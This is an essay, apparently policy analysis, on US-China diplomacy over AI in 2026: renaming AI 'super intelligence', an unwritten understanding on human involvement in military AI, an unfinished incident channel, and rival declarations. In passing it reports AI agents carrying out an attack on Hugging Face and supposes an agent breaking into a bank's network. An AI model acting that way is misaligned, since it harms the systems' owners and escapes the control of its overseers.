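| AI incidents | A channel between the governments | A channel between the governments |
| Human control, November | Humans take part in military decisions | The two countries work together to keep AI under human control |

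The difference over purpose matters because two governments can exchange views without changing their plans. To prevent misuse jointly, they must agree on what counts as misuse and what each will do about it. The incident channel is the clearest case in which both governments described the same practical step.

### Renaming AI "super intelligence"

Trump wants American documents to use "super intelligence", or SI, because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. He signed an executive order to make the change, according to Daily Excelsior's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Safeguard AI Supply Chains*. The White House said in September that China had agreed to use the new term.

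China's foreign ministry responded politely but did not quite confirm this. Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'* quotes its spokesperson as saying that Beijing "respects the phrase used by the US side". The spokesperson then continued to say "artificial intelligence". In its account of a later meeting, the ministry used "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's remarks and "AI" when reporting Xi's. The disagreement is small, but if two governments can leave a meeting with different accounts of a single word, they can also leave one with different accounts of a limit on weapons.

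The new name also causes trouble for anyone who wants to limit superintelligence in the older sense of an intellect far beyond our own, because the American usage covers existing chatbots. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay titled "Superintelligence is Arriving", by which he plainly meant something that did not exist yet. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted it and called for a ban on "artificial superintelligence", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An official who followed the government's terminology could misread her as wanting to ban all AI.

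The October 2025 statement against superintelligence had at least made "superintelligence" a well-known name for a danger. Campaigners can define the term each time they use it, but a focal point works best when people understand it without a definition. A later president could reverse the renaming with another order.

### Human involvement in military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on television that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military AI. He called the agreement very important. In one sense it went further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

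The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent describing the agreement in several ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

Suppose an officer orders an attack, and drones then choose their own targets for six hours. If humans must be involved in any military decision, somebody has to take part each time a drone picks a target, but if a human only has to be involved in launching a major operation, the officer's order is enough. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which actions are major and how much human participation is enough, and that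 neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a still broader account, reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That is compatible with what Bessent said but does not confirm it. VOA adds that no written statement from the talks included the military understanding. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*, an article for The Epoch Times, that Trump told journalists the two leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails". The newspaper asked the White House for more detail but had received no answer by publication.

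Beijing may have accepted the point in private and preferred not to publicize it. But a Chinese general who heard about the agreement only from American television would have little reason to change a plan. If China built an autonomous system for major attacks, American diplomats could not object by quoting a Chinese promise. Gilbert's entitlement to complain depends on both sides admitting that they made a commitment.

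Bessent also said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which is hard to accept. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. Keeping a person in the chain of command takes time, so each military may worry that doing so will make it slower than an enemy that does not. In that case, the promise is useful only if each side expects the other to keep it. Liao also warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommended.

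There is no evidence yet that either military has changed its plans. A 2012 Pentagon directive already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so American forces might comply with the weaker versions of the agreement without changing anything. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. It would be good evidence that the agreement had influenced American plans if the command's rules for major attacks referred to the understanding with China, or required a human decision that earlier plans had left to software.

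### The unfinished incident channel

The channel for AI incidents is a better test of a shared purpose, because officials have to build it together. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed it in September. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reports that by mid-November it was not yet operational and the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent had said the two sides would use the November talks to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

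A delay of less than two months is not in itself a bad sign. The United States and the Soviet Union took about ten weeks to get their crisis hotline working after agreeing on it in June 1963. But an AI channel is harder to set up than the hotline, which mainly needed equipment and operators because leaders could decide for themselves when to use it. If an American company discovered that one of its AI agents had entered a Chinese bank's network, American officials would need to hear about it quickly from the company, decide whether it was serious enough to report, and persuade Beijing that it was an accident. Reporting it might also reveal a weakness in the company's security.

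Each government probably wants the channel for somewhat different reasons. Washington worries about attacks that use Chinese models, while Beijing has reason to worry about agents from American companies. On Bratman's account, these differences need not matter, since both governments could use the same channel for both purposes. The differences would become a problem if one side used the channel to gather intelligence and the other stopped reporting honestly.

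### The American and Chinese cases

Trump told the APEC summit that AI was the greatest transformation since the Industrial Revolution, that Americans had just invented it, and that it could bring prosperity to people around the world. He said it was almost completely good but had some bad elements that people had to manage carefully. He therefore opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that might control or stifle it, as Interfax-Ukraine and VOA report.

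His administration also sees American leadership as a safety measure. Bessent argued that attacks using AI came from foreign models, mostly Chinese, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. On this view, a global regulator could weaken the defender along with the attacker. Bessent's first claim is too strong, since OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face in July. But the argument deserves an answer, because a defender with better AI may find weaknesses in software before an attacker does.

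The administration does not reject all rules. Frudd quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A government can oppose a world regulator and still make a limited agreement with its main rival without contradicting itself. American officials may also find such an agreement easier to defend at home, because they can change or leave it without involving some 190 other states.

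China says AI should benefit all humanity. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference, according to Asia Times (2026). In November Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed groups. When the UN committee split over Russia's draft, China voted with most of the developing countries that wanted more access to the technology.

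This position also serves China's interests. A country that cannot buy the best American chips gains from a rule against exclusive groups, and partners in poorer countries may adopt Chinese models. Chinese commentators said that Washington wanted to talk because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage. Neither side's interests make its argument insincere. Poorer countries do risk exclusion, and Americans have reason to worry about sharing powerful technology with a military rival.

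The American and Chinese governments share a fairly narrow purpose. Both want to avoid an accidental crisis and stop criminals from misusing AI, and both say that people should stay in control. They disagree about whether American leadership makes the world safer, so the American plan to preserve that lead conflicts with the Chinese plan to end it. They can make a deal on incidents without settling that dispute, but not a deal to slow development, because slowing down would affect who is ahead.

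### Rival texts and their common signatories

The United States has also been gathering signatures for its own texts. In October it led 16 other countries in endorsing the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science. The ministers promised to give researchers more access to AI tools, data and computing power, and to support talented young scientists, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). These promises don't limit what AI developers may do.

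The San Francisco Declaration followed on 15 November, four days before the Shenzhen meeting. Ten countries in Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, agreed to act together against economic coercion and "non-market policies", a phrase American officials often use about China, and to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Daily Excelsior reports that they called the protection of supply chains a "shared endeavour" and planned five working groups to carry "common purpose into common practice". Such groups could do what Bratman requires, since officials who meet regularly can find conflicts between their plans and adjust them.

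| | Call for Control, September | Kyoto Vision, October | San Francisco Declaration, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Keep frontier AI under human control | Speed up science with AI | Secure AI supply chains |
| States taking part | 20, plus the European Commission | 17 | 10 |
| United States | No | Yes | Yes |
| China | No | No | No |
| Next step | Explore an international institution | More access and funding for researchers | Five working groups |

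One text can weaken another as a focal point if they give different answers to the same question. If one treaty required drivers to keep left and another required them to keep right, neither would help much. These texts mostly address different questions, so a country can protect chip factories, give scientists more computing power and require companies to test dangerous models at the same time.

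Germany and Kazakhstan endorsed both the Call for Control and the Kyoto Vision, Australia joined the Call and the San Francisco Declaration, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates joined all three. This overlap is weaker evidence of a common purpose than it looks, because signing each text required little of governments. Signing several texts also does not show what a government would do if they conflicted.

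The two purposes could conflict over knowledge. The San Francisco signatories count knowledge among the sensitive technologies they want to protect, while Bessent wanted to share with China ways of testing advanced AI. A test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon might be useful to a Chinese safety team, but a weapons scientist might also learn from it what to look for. An American official would then have to choose between the two purposes, and neither text appears to settle which comes first.

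Ministers also have limited time for AI meetings, and a company that dislikes one text can point to a less demanding one. AI executives could reasonably conclude from the American texts that the US government will reward them for building faster, whatever twenty other states have requested.

Incident reporting is the most promising common ground. The leaders who signed the Call for Control want governments to share reports of serious incidents, the Paris signatories support early warning, and the United States and China have agreed to build a channel. "Human control" appears in even more texts, but it can refer to an officer ordering an attack, an engineer switching off a model or a society deciding its own future. Incident reporting has a narrower meaning, and governments can make their plans compatible by agreeing on who reports what, to whom and how quickly.

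These agreements would reinforce one another if they used the same definition of a serious incident. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are well placed to propose one, since they belong to both the American-led group and the group of leaders who want international oversight. They could take it to the San Francisco working group on security and to the talks about an international institution. If Washington and Beijing then used the same definition for their channel, a company that lost control of an AI agent would not have to work out which government's definition applied.
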